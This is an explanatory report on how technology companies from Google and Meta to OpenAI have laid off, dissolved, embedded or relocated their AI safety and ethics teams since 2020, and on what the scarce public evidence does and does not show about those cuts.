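# How technology companies cut, dissolve and rehire AI safety and ethics teams, and what this shows about the labour market

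## What are AI safety and ethics teams, and when has one been cut?

AI safety and ethics teams are groups of employees at technology companies whose main job is to find and prevent harm from the AI systems their colleagues build. Companies began to hire for this work in numbers in the late 2010s, when public trust in the technology sector was falling. Many firms responded by publishing principles and hiring experts in fairness and transparency, according to *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), an interview study of people who took those jobs. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, also employ researchers who study rarer and larger dangers, such as people losing control of a model.

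Since 2020 large technology companies have repeatedly created, shrunk, merged and closed AI safety and ethics teams, while hiring for the same skills elsewhere. Headlines tend to use the word "disbanded" whether a team's members lost their jobs or continued their work under a new manager.

### Four kinds of work

Technical safety researchers study the models themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI developers twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists several specialities in this field, including dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something harmful, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model's network. For example, OpenAI's staff tested gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, by training it further on biology and hacking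 to estimate how dangerous malicious users could make it.

Ethics staff, called responsible AI staff at many companies, work on fairness, bias, transparency and social harm in products. In a typical task, a fairness evaluation, they run the model on data about different demographic groups, compare its performance across them, and report the gaps to the engineers. One ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that engineers tended to reply, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Laws and research often don't set a passing score, so the ethics worker has to argue for one.

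Trust and safety staff write and enforce the rules on what users may do and post on a platform. Their most basic task is to watch a video that software has flagged and decide whether it breaks the rules. A person still has to look because the software mistakes fingers shaped like a gun for a firearm and stains on a wall for blood, according to a former TikTok employee whose account Moise (2026) relays in *Moderarea postărilor pe TikTok se schimbă radical*.

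AI governance staff handle policies, risk records, audits and legal compliance, including accident reports. The EU has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission describes as voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page contains the part that applies to the most advanced models. A company that signs has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure in which its model played a part. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. Somebody has to notice the incident, identify the model involved, record what happened and send the report to the EU's AI Office in time.

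The four groups overlap. Ali and colleagues found ethics workers in dedicated responsible AI teams at some companies and in trust and safety or "civic integrity" teams at others. Frontier developers divide the work in other ways. When the Future of Life Institute asked them to describe their technical safety teams, the Chinese developer Z.ai listed a single "Safety Center" that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects under two leaders. Anthropic listed the group that builds safeguards for its products alongside its interpretability researchers.

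"Responsible AI" is the broadest term. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, uses it to cover reliability, human oversight, environmental sustainability and governance. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) calls the same group of about 90 people a "safety team" in its headline and a "responsibility team" in its summary. The group's work includes spotting cybersecurity threats in new models. Translation adds to the confusion because the Portuguese word *segurança* means both safety and security. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) uses *segurança de IA* for risk assessment, chatbot testing and protection against malicious commands.

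Counting teams by name gives the wrong answer when a company drops a team's name but keeps its work, or changes the work under the same name.

### What "disbanding" can mean

At least six different events reach the public under that word.

- A layoff ends the jobs. TikTok cut trust and safety posts in July 2026, the second year running, as Lo reported in *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*.
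- Dissolution with reassignment ends the unit and sends its members to other work in the same company. OpenAI did this with its mission alignment team in February 2026, according to Çıtak (2026) in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*.
- Embedding moves the staff into the research or product teams whose work they assess. In 2024 OpenAI folded the remaining members of its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI more capable than people, into its broader research, as Fortune (2024) reported.
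- Relocation shifts a whole team under a different chain of command. Google's 2026 transfer of the 90-person group out of its DeepMind laboratory and into global affairs, close to the company's lobbyists, is a case.
- Sometimes a leader resigns and a merger follows. OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 as the company combined safety with research under a new vice-president, a change that Stan (2026) described in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.
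- A company may also dismiss someone for alleged misconduct. Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, co-leader of its Ethical AI team, in February 2021 for alleged breaches of its code of conduct and security policies.

These types overlap. The end of Superalignment was both a dissolution and an embedding, and it came just after both of the team's leaders had left. The people involved may also disagree about what happened. Ali and colleagues write of the computer scientist Timnit Gebru's "departure" from Google, while a newspaper article they cite uses the word "firing" in its headline. Reporters also confuse the types. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) uses "staff cuts" for a reorganisation in which nobody appears to have lost a job, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denies that the reorganisation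 disbanded the team.

A layoff makes people with unusual skills available to every rival employer on the same day, while a reassignment puts nobody on the labour market, at least at first. Some of the reassigned may resign months later, and by then few outsiders will connect their resignations with the reorganisation.

### Four tests of a real cut

An organisation chart is a poor guide to whether a company now does less safety and ethics work, so it helps to ask about four things separately: the number of staff, their authority to delay a launch, their access to models and computing power, and their budget. The safety chapter of the EU Code has a similar list, requiring managers to ensure that the people responsible for risk have adequate staff, money, information and computing resources. That list leaves out the power to stop a release, which is a reason to ask about it first.

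The interview evidence is also strongest on authority. Most of the ethics workers who spoke to Ali and colleagues could not require changes to a product before launch. They relied on persuasion, friendly middle managers and presenting fairness problems as flaws in product quality. A former engineer and ethics worker at a large company recalled that sometimes no vice-president would back the team if that meant getting in the way of a launch. A small minority described a mandatory impact assessment at the start of development and a committee that had to approve any use the assessment marked as sensitive. At frontier developers, it is often hard to tell from outside how much authority such teams have. In its index, the Future of Life Institute says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of the executives, and it urges OpenAI to remove its leaders' power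 to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

Headcount is easier to understand but also easier to misread. The Institute told companies to count each person once, by primary team, so that a researcher who helps three groups isn't counted three times. Headcount is even less reliable when companies embed safety staff in other teams, because those people remain employed but how much of their time still goes to safety depends on their new manager.

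Testers can have different degrees of access to a model. Those who get only the public version, with its filters on, learn what an ordinary user would see. To find out what the model could do for someone who got round the filters, they need a version without them, or a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. To study why the model behaves as it does, they need access to its internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. The Institute uses roughly this scale to grade outside testers' access, and it works as well for employees. Computing power should also count as part of access, because a team with low priority for processors may not finish its evaluation before the launch date.

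The main question about an ethics team's budget is who controls it. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said an ethics review can require paying for a new dataset to replace a faulty one, new labels for an old one, or staff time to run the evaluation. Where nobody had set funds aside, ethics workers sometimes tried to persuade the product team to pay from its own project budget, which left the team under review to decide how much review it got.

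A team can pass three of these tests and fail the fourth. At Norvane, an invented company, forty people test every new model, and no model can launch until the head of testing signs the release checklist. Then the chief executive reorganises the company. All forty keep their jobs, salaries, computing allowance and early access to models, but the head of testing is now "consulted" instead of signing. The testers later find that a new model will guide a novice through an attack on a hospital's network. The head of testing writes a memo, the head of product replies, and the model launches on schedule. Before the reorganisation, the launch would have waited three weeks for a fix.

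Conversely, Norvane could have a stronger check on its launches with fewer safety staff and no safety team. It could abolish the testing team, lay off ten of its forty members, and place the other thirty in engineering groups with the right to block releases there.

Nobody knows how many real teams are in the position of the forty after the reorganisation, but Ali and colleagues found signs that some are. A director at a large technology company reported never having needed to consult the fairness team, and thought small teams could not keep auditing every product. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at big firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. This is a tiny sample of acquaintances, but a team that product managers have never heard of is unlikely to be holding up their launches. Sociologists call this sort of gap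 between stated policy and daily practice decoupling.

### Why outsiders know so little

Companies publish almost none of the information needed to apply the four tests. The Future of Life Institute asked developers for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each safety team. Five companies returned the survey, and one of them, Z.ai, gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but did not give their sizes. Regulation has not filled the gap so far. Signatories of the EU Code publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk, so they can comply without publishing staffing figures.

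Companies are similarly silent about layoffs. TikTok did not answer when The Straits Times asked how many people in Singapore had lost their jobs. The scale of Meta's cuts among content moderators is known from workers, who described "skeleton teams" after layoffs removed half or two-thirds of some groups, according to Guardian reporting summarised in *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). A Meta spokesperson responded that the newer AI systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and catch 10 per cent more violations. Both accounts may be true, because the spokesperson's figures describe the software's performance rather than staffing.

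Most public information therefore comes from leaks and departing employees. Few people will talk, even when promised anonymity. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews, and many of those who refused cited non-disclosure agreements or the advice of company lawyers. Four of the 25 refused to be recorded. Some workers are also bound by non-disparagement clauses, which forbid them to criticise their employer, and the Future of Life Institute's index faults Meta for actively enforcing one. Those who do speak may give accurate accounts, but they are an unrepresentative group. They are more likely than their colleagues to have a grievance, because contented researchers on growing teams have little reason to call a journalist.

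Growth is also harder to report because it seldom happens on a particular day. A closure has a date, a name and often a leaked memo, whereas a team might grow from twelve people to thirty one hire at a time. Heinz and Swinnen (2015) measured a related imbalance in *Media slant in economic news*. They found ten times as many German articles about companies cutting jobs as about companies adding them, and more than twenty times as many per job. According to an earlier version, *Media Bias in Economic News*, the articles came from the newspaper Die Welt between December 2000 and September 2008, a period in which German unemployment fell.

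By contrast, *Do economic news outlets prefer bad news?*, a post on the staff blog of Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, draws on nearly 40 years of coverage in major US newspapers. It finds that the apparent preference for bad news disappears after adjusting for the fact that unemployment rises fast and falls slowly, and that journalists look ahead. But that study is about a national statistic, while the German study counts stories about individual employers, which are much closer to stories about one company's safety team. The German figure comes from a single newspaper before 2009, so it cannot be used to correct for bias in AI news, but it does make it likely that closures are over-represented.

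TikTok's 2026 reorganisation is a small example of the pattern. The headline of Moise's article mentions the 300 posts that the company planned to cut in Ireland. Further down, the article quotes TikTok's claim that the same reorganisation would create hundreds of specialised posts in Dublin and that some of the affected staff would be offered a transfer. TikTok has an obvious interest in making that claim, and "hundreds" is vague, but someone who read only the headline would not know about it.

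Errors of this kind can then enter the record. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a database of AI incidents. Its AI-generated entry of 16 August 2026, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), presents the disputed closure of the Preparedness team as fact, so a researcher who counted closures from such entries would include it.

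The same researcher would miss Norvane. Nobody there lost a job and no team closed, so there was nothing to report, and the researcher's tables would list the forty testers as a function that had held steady.

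## How did Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Meta shrink their ethics teams from 2020 to 2024?

Google, Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and the Amazon-owned streaming site Twitch lost AI ethics staff between 2020 and 2024 through dismissals, layoffs and transfers. Unlike the reorganisation at Norvane, these changes reached the press, often within days, because the people affected posted about them or talked to reporters. The teams were small, and most were only a few years old. Meta's, the largest whose size was reported, had just under 40 members. Many of the staff moved to other jobs at the same company.

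### Google's Ethical AI group, 2020–21

Google's Ethical AI team studied racial bias in facial recognition and how to define fairness in software that screens job applications or filters posts. It published academic research, and some of its work went into Google products, including a tool for reducing bias in machine-learning models, according to The New Republic's *The Sad Implosion of Google’s Ethical A.I*. Margaret Mitchell founded the team and led it with Timnit Gebru, whose 2018 study found that facial analysis software was wrong about 35 per cent of the time on dark-skinned women and hardly ever on white men.

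The dispute began with a paper Gebru co-wrote on large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots. The Swaddle's *Open Letters by Tech Industry, Google Employees Criticize Google's Lack of Transparency* lists four problems the paper raised: the carbon footprint of training, racist and sexist text in the training data, benefits that go mainly to wealthy organisations in Western countries, and the models' ability to fool their users. Gebru's former colleagues wrote in an open letter that Google approved the paper in October 2020 and withdrew its permission in November without written feedback. Gebru then emailed an internal group, Brain Women and Allies, to complain of the "silencing of marginalised voices" and of an order to retract the paper.

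Gebru left Google in December 2020, and the two sides have never agreed on how. Google's leaders maintained that she resigned, while Gebru said Google had accepted a resignation she never offered. According to TRT World's *Google fires another lead AI ethics researcher*, she quoted a message in which the company called parts of her email "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Her social media profile still says that Google fired her for writing about the dangers of large language models and for raising awareness of workplace discrimination. Press accounts have tended to give only the first reason. In August 2026, Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* introduced her as someone Google fired for writing the paper. But in the message she quoted, the company objected to her email, so by its account the paper was at most an indirect cause.

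More than 2,000 Google employees and thousands of academics signed a petition accusing the company of censoring research. Ali Alkhatib, a research fellow at the University of San Francisco, wrote that readers could no longer be confident that Google had not removed the more radical recommendations from its papers. Google investigated the affair internally and did not publish the results.

Google then dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. It had suspended her in January for downloading and sharing company documents, and later said she had taken business-sensitive files and other employees' private data. Axios reported that the documents were meant to show discriminatory treatment of Gebru. This account of her motive is largely compatible with Google's account of the copying.

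A day earlier, Google had put its responsible AI teams under a single executive, Marian Croak. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described the move as an attempt to stabilise them. Croak had been a vice-president at the company for six years, and her work had included keeping its websites running and bringing public Wi-Fi to India's railways.

Google removed or lost both leaders of the team but did not lay off or dissolve the team itself. Several other senior people left afterwards, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Google Walkout, a group of activist employees, wrote that the company had "chosen to dismantle its AI ethics work", which overstates what had happened by then.

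Two years later the Financial Times reported that Google had also cut responsible AI jobs during the general layoffs of early 2023, but gave no number. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) reported that a Google spokesperson called the claims inaccurate and said the company was "continuing to invest in these teams". The closest available figure is for Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds content moderation tools. PYMNTS (2023) relayed reports that its workforce had shrunk by at least a third within weeks. But Jigsaw's work is closer to trust and safety than to AI ethics, so this figure doesn't settle whether Google cut responsible AI jobs.

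### Meta's Responsible Innovation team, September 2022

Margaret Stewart, a vice-president at Facebook, set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to help product teams identify ways their products might harm society. The team had around two dozen members, including engineers and ethics specialists, and consulted privacy experts, academics and users from outside the company, according to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022). It advised Facebook Dating not to let people filter potential partners by race, according to PC Gamer, which cited The Wall Street Journal.

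The Journal reported in September 2022 that Meta, as Facebook was by then called, had dissolved the team. A year earlier, Stewart had published a blog post on why she was optimistic about it. The team's leader, Zvika Krieger, had left earlier in 2022, according to Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'* (2022). A Meta representative said that most members would move to other roles but that the company could not guarantee them all a job.

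Engadget wrote that Meta gave no reason for the change. GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team* reported one from the same Journal story, saying that Meta still backed the team's goals but preferred teams working on specific issues to one general team. Taylor attributed the closure to cost. In July Meta had reported its first fall in revenue since it listed on the stock market, its shares had lost more than half their value that year, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told staff that teams would shrink. But moving most of two dozen people to new posts saves very little money.

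In March 2023 Meta told Fortune, without giving a number, that most former members of the team were still at the company and worked directly with product teams. Meta had laid off 11,000 people four months earlier, so if the claim is accurate, most of them also kept their jobs through the first big round of cuts. It is less clear what happened to their work. An ethicist inside the dating team could still object to a race filter, but would now answer to the people building it.

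### Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, November 2022

Twitter formed its Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team in 2021, in the months after the Google dismissals, to audit its own algorithms for bias and unintended harm. Staff called the team META, but it had no connection to the company Meta. Gizmodo (2022) described it as unusual because it recruited well-known researchers who openly criticised large technology companies. Its director, Rumman Chowdhury, ran a public "bias bounty", a contest for outsiders to find bias in one of Twitter's algorithms. Twitter also stopped using software that cropped photos automatically after the team found evidence of racial bias in it.

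Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in late October 2022. On the evening of 3 November, as the company emailed its roughly 7,500 employees about coming layoffs, members of its ethics team, known as META, began to lose access to their accounts. Kristian Lum, one of the team's researchers, wrote that "the entire META team minus one" had gone. AdExchanger (2023), relaying a CNBC report, said the team went from 17 people to one.

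Twitter said in its email that it was reducing its workforce "to place Twitter on a healthy path". It gave no separate reason for cutting the ethics team and did not answer Gizmodo's questions about whether the work would continue. Musk was also seeking up to $1 billion a year in infrastructure savings, so a financial motive is plausible. Chowdhury thought there was another reason too. In a Wired quotation reproduced by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), she said that outsiders misread ethics teams as part of a "woke liberal agenda" when they did "scientific work". She was describing what the team feared before the takeover, and Musk's reasons may have been simpler.

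Six former employees told Wired that the team had expected the cut and hurried to publish internal studies on disinformation and AI ethics before the sale closed. Business Insider quoted one of them as saying, "We can stick a flag in the ground and say it exists." Former staff also described unfinished research on political bias that might have helped platforms avoid unfairly penalising particular viewpoints, which Musk often accused the old Twitter of doing.

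Twitter's ethics team lost 16 of its 17 members, or 94 per cent, a larger share than the company as a whole. Internal emails suggested that about half of all staff would go in the first round, and by January 2023 roughly 5,000 of the 7,500, or two-thirds, had left, according to Fortune's *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety* (2023). AdExchanger put the layoffs in trust and safety at only 15 per cent, but Fortune reported further cuts there in January, and it is unclear whether the figure includes them. Twitter closed its whole human rights team on the same day as it cut the ethics team.

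### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, October 2022 to March 2023

Microsoft's case is the best documented, because Platformer obtained audio of a meeting with the team and spoke to several members. The Ethics and Society team applied the company's AI principles, which a separate Office of Responsible AI wrote, to decisions about particular products. One former employee said that people would read the principles and not know how they applied, so the team's job was to show them and to write rules where there were none. The team also made Judgment Call, a role-playing game that helped designers imagine how a product might hurt someone.

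Microsoft's ethics and society team had roughly 30 people at its largest, in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven. Most of the others transferred elsewhere within the company.

John Montgomery, the corporate vice-president in charge, explained the change to the team in a meeting. He said that pressure from the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly was "very very high". One employee asked him to reconsider. He declined, but said of the team, "It's not that it's going away — it's that it's evolving." He said the central group was handing its work to people in the product teams.

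On 6 March 2023 Montgomery told the remaining members in a video meeting that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all. Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*, citing the Financial Times, dates the closure to January, the month of Microsoft's general layoffs. Platformer's March date looks more reliable because its account gives the day and hour of the call. Both report that fewer than ten people were left.

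Microsoft said it had spread the work out, and that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people responsible for putting its AI principles into practice. It told CNN that "hundreds" of employees worked on these issues, some of them in new responsible AI teams that had grown a good deal. The Office of Responsible AI stayed open, and by Platformer's count Microsoft still had three groups working on AI risk. If the company's figures are accurate, its record is much better than Twitter's, but it did not say how many of the hundreds did this work full-time.

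Former members said the closure left a gap in product design rather than in policy writing. "We've exposed the business to risk and human beings to risk," one of them told Platformer. In one of its last projects, in 2022, the team tested Bing Image Creator, a tool based on OpenAI's image model DALL-E. The team found that a short prompt with an artist's name and a medium such as "painting" could produce pictures almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. In a memo, the researchers warned of damage to artists and to Microsoft's brand. They proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace to sell artists' real work to people who searched for their names.

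Employees say Microsoft adopted neither idea. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch in response to the memo, and it may have done so in some other way. It released the tool in a handful of countries in October 2022, the month the team shrank to seven. Advice in this field is often ignored even where nobody closes the team. In a survey of algorithm auditors cited by Ali and colleagues, 80 per cent said they had made recommendations that their clients did not carry out.

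### Twitch, March 2023

Twitch's cuts came two weeks after Microsoft's. On Monday 20 March 2023 Amazon announced 9,000 layoffs, on top of 18,000 it had already confirmed, and Twitch's new chief executive, Dan Clancy, said 400 of the jobs would be at Twitch. That was about 15 per cent of its staff, according to Liao's *Twitch lays off employees via Google Meet video calls*. Employees learned that Friday whether they had lost their jobs, usually from a calendar invitation sent 15 to 30 minutes before the call. Liao listed Responsible AI among the affected areas, along with marketing, customer support and trust and safety.

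Clancy attributed the layoffs to user and revenue growth that had not met expectations. PC Gamer's *Twitch lays off more than 400 employees* also quoted him blaming "the current macroeconomic environment". He gave no specific reason for cutting responsible AI.

The size of Twitch's responsible AI group is unknown, as is the share laid off. The Financial Times reported that Amazon had laid off the whole unit. CNN, relying on former employees and public posts, reported only that Twitch had laid off some of the people who worked on responsible AI and trust and safety. Two of those former employees spoke anonymously because they feared losing severance pay. One, who had worked on safety, thought the company felt able to make cuts because it had recently outsourced more of its handling of user reports. The other predicted that safety and ethics problems would become more common as AI spread, and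 said it was "high time that companies should invest".

Katie Paul, director of the Tech Transparency Project, a research group that studies online platforms, told CNN that Twitter had "provided cover" for other companies by moving first. The dates only partly support this for ethics teams. Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022 and Microsoft cut its ethics team to seven people in October, both before Musk's layoffs at Twitter. Twitter's example could have influenced the later closure of Microsoft's team and the cuts at Twitch, but the trend had already started.

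### Meta's Responsible AI team, 2022–23

Meta's second ethics group, the Responsible AI team, worked on the harms of the company's AI systems, whereas Responsible Innovation had advised on products of every kind. Meta restructured the Responsible AI team several times before disbanding it. In the summer of 2022, the company reorganised its whole AI division and moved the team into a group called Social Impact, and staff cuts followed.

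The only head counts come from Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, an article partly produced with AI tools that summarises reporting by Insider. It says the team began with 30 people in 2020, grew to nearly 40 and then fell to an estimated 25. These figures are third-hand and partly estimated, so they give only a rough idea of the team's size.

The team's work also shifted towards legal compliance, according to Benzinga. One insider described the aim as making sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Jerome Pesenti, who had run Meta's AI group before leaving, told Insider that he found this change "reasonable", though not everyone on the team did. The team published more than 20 "system cards", public documents that explain how Facebook and Instagram choose what to recommend. Some colleagues thought these had taken too long.

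In November 2023, The Information reported, citing an internal post, that Meta was breaking up its Responsible AI team. Most members would join the generative AI group, which Meta had formed that February to build products such as chatbots and image tools, according to Reuters. Others would move to AI infrastructure. A spokesperson said the move would "bring the staff closer to the development of core products and technologies". The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure* reports that Meta spokesman Jon Carvill said the staff would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

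ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* acknowledged that Meta had a point, since people inside a product group can raise problems while there is still time to fix them. It also reported that an earlier restructuring had left only a "shell of a team", so by November Meta had fewer people to move into product groups than its statement implied. There were no reports of layoffs in this last step.

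Repeated reorganisation makes ethics work harder even when everyone keeps their job. Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that constant restructuring cut them off from knowledge held elsewhere in the company and from the people whose cooperation they needed. These workers depend heavily on knowing whom to ask, because they cannot order product teams to change anything. Meta's team was merged, cut, given a new emphasis on compliance and broken up in about a year and a half.

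### Google's Responsible Innovation team, 2024

Google also had a Responsible Innovation team (RESIN), which reviewed internal projects for compliance with the company's AI principles. Early in 2024 the team's founder and leader, Jen Gennai, left suddenly, and Google moved 90 per cent of the team to trust and safety, within its global affairs division, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. The number of people moved is unclear without the team's size. Some employees doubted that Google could still develop AI responsibly. Two years later Google also moved its DeepMind responsibility group to global affairs.

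### Did ethics staff fare worse than their colleagues?

Ethics staff were a tiny part of the general layoffs, but there were few of them to begin with. The Financial Times counted dozens of ethics staff laid off across Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter, at a time when technology companies had cut more than 300,000 jobs since the start of 2022. It is fairer to compare the share of ethics staff who lost their jobs with the share of all staff who did. Only Twitter's numbers allow that comparison with any confidence, and its ethics team lost a much larger share of its staff than the rest of the company did.

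Twitch, like Twitter, probably cut its responsible AI staff more deeply than its workforce as a whole. The Financial Times reported that Amazon laid off Twitch's entire responsible AI unit, while Twitch overall lost about 15 per cent of its staff. CNN reported that only some of the unit were laid off, in which case its share of job losses could have been higher or lower than Twitch's.

Whether Microsoft cut its ethics staff more deeply than its other employees depends on who counts as ethics staff. The Ethics and Society team lost all its members, while the company's 10,000 layoffs were a small fraction of its workforce. But most of the team had transferred by October, so only about seven people faced a layoff in March. That is a few per cent at most of the "hundreds" who Microsoft says work on responsible AI. By that measure, its ethics staff may have fared no worse than its other employees,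 but only Microsoft knows who the hundreds are.

Meta's figures are too vague to show whether it cut ethics staff more heavily than other employees. It laid off 11,000 people, or 13 per cent of its workforce, in November 2022, according to VentureBeat. The same proportion of the Responsible Innovation team, which had about 24 members, would be three people. Meta said that "most" members found new posts, so one person might have left, or ten. The Responsible AI team seems to have shrunk by around 15 from a peak of nearly 40, or more than a third. Across the company, the two rounds of layoffs cut about a quarter of jobs, if the 21,000 cuts that AdExchanger lists include the 11,000 from November, as they appear to. The Responsible AI team therefore seems to have shrunk by a larger proportion, but some of the 15 may have moved to other teams or resigned.

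Even a reliable figure for job losses on one team would be weak evidence that companies singled out ethics work. Companies often choose layoffs by project, so a cut of 13 per cent can eliminate one team and leave another untouched. Meta's November layoffs also eliminated Probability, a 50-person research team that worked on machine-learning infrastructure, but this was not generally seen as a sign that Meta had lost interest in machine learning. To show that companies singled out ethics teams, one would need a list of all such teams, including those that survived, and the share of each that was laid off.

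The table gives the cases in order of date. "Company-wide cuts" means general layoffs around the same time.

| Team | When | Reported size | What happened to the staff | Company-wide cuts | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Ethical AI | Dec 2020 – Feb 2021 | No firm count | Both leaders left, at least one by dismissal; the team got a new executive | Not part of a layoff | TRT World, The Swaddle |
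| Meta, Responsible Innovation | Sept 2022 | About 24, then 0 | Most reassigned | 13% in Nov 2022 | Taylor, VentureBeat |
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | Nov 2022 | 17, then 1 | Laid off | About half at first, two-thirds by Jan 2023 | AdExchanger, Gizmodo, Fortune |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Oct 2022 – Mar 2023 | About 30 in 2020, then 7, then 0 | Most transferred; the last group cut in the layoffs | 10,000 jobs | Platformer |
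| Twitch, responsible AI | Mar 2023 | Unknown | Some or all laid off | About 15% | Liao, CNN, Bove |
| Meta, Responsible AI | 2022 – Nov 2023 | Nearly 40, then about 25, then 0 | Some cuts, then moves to generative AI and infrastructure | 13% in Nov 2022, then a second round | Benzinga, Reuters |
| Google, Responsible Innovation | 2024 | No firm count | Leader left; 90% moved to trust and safety | No comparable figure | Digital Watch |

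## What has happened to safety teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI developers since 2024?

OpenAI has closed at least three safety teams since 2024, and Google has moved a group of about 90 people out of DeepMind. As far as outsiders can tell, almost nobody lost a job in these reorganisations. Most of the people who left OpenAI's safety teams resigned, and the company accused the few it dismissed of mishandling information. In the preceding period, by contrast, Twitter laid off nearly its whole ethics team in an evening.

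### Superalignment and the departures of 2024

Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023. By December the company had stopped looking for a successor and divided the work among three teams, according to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), which relayed a report in The Information. Safety Systems dealt with the safe release of models, Preparedness assessed the dangers of foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT), and Superalignment worked on controlling AI more capable than people.

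When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, it pledged 20 per cent of its computing power to the work, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). Companies very rarely publish figures for a safety team's resources. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. In December 2023 the team published its first results, a method that might one day let people supervise machines more intelligent than themselves.

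The team lasted less than a year. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a team member, and Pavel Izmailov, who had moved from the team to research on reasoning. After an internal investigation, OpenAI allegedly dismissed them for leaking, but it was unclear what they had leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Sutskever and Leike both left in May. After Wired reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. He also complained that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which suggests that the 20 per cent pledge did not work as announced.

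More resignations followed over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Only about 16 of them were left by August, according to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, rather than coordinating their departures.

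Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI, but his estimate roughly matches the departures that are publicly known. Goldman listed eight people who had left besides Sutskever and Leike, including John Schulman, another co-founder. Those ten, Kokotajlo himself and the two dismissed researchers make 13, close to the 14 or so departures that his figures imply. The match may be partly coincidence, since he did not publish his list of 30 and some of the 13 may not have been on it. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record, but did not give its own count.

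Kokotajlo was counting people who worked on future, more powerful systems, while other OpenAI staff worked on the safety of the models it was already selling. He also said some former members of Superalignment had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. The month the team closed, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical decisions, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board. A committee and a director can question management, but they don't do the research that the departed staff did.

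By the end of 2024, all three of OpenAI's safety teams from December 2023 had lost their leaders. In July OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Madry, the head of Preparedness, to work on reasoning, though it told CNBC that he would still do core safety work (*OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*). Lilian Weng, who had run Safety Systems, left the company in November, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

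### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. The company closed it in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. According to Fortune (2024), Brundage said that part of the team's work would pass to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, but did not say where the other staff would go. Fortune also linked his departure to difficulties over research he wanted to publish. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI six months before Brundage, had made a similar complaint that August, describing a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish about the risks of AGI.

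OpenAI created another team, Mission Alignment, with six or seven members, a month before it closed AGI Readiness. According to Çıtak, the team's main task was to communicate the company's goals to the public and its own staff, and its wider objective was to keep AGI development in line with human interests. OpenAI itself said the team worked to make its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", as Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*.

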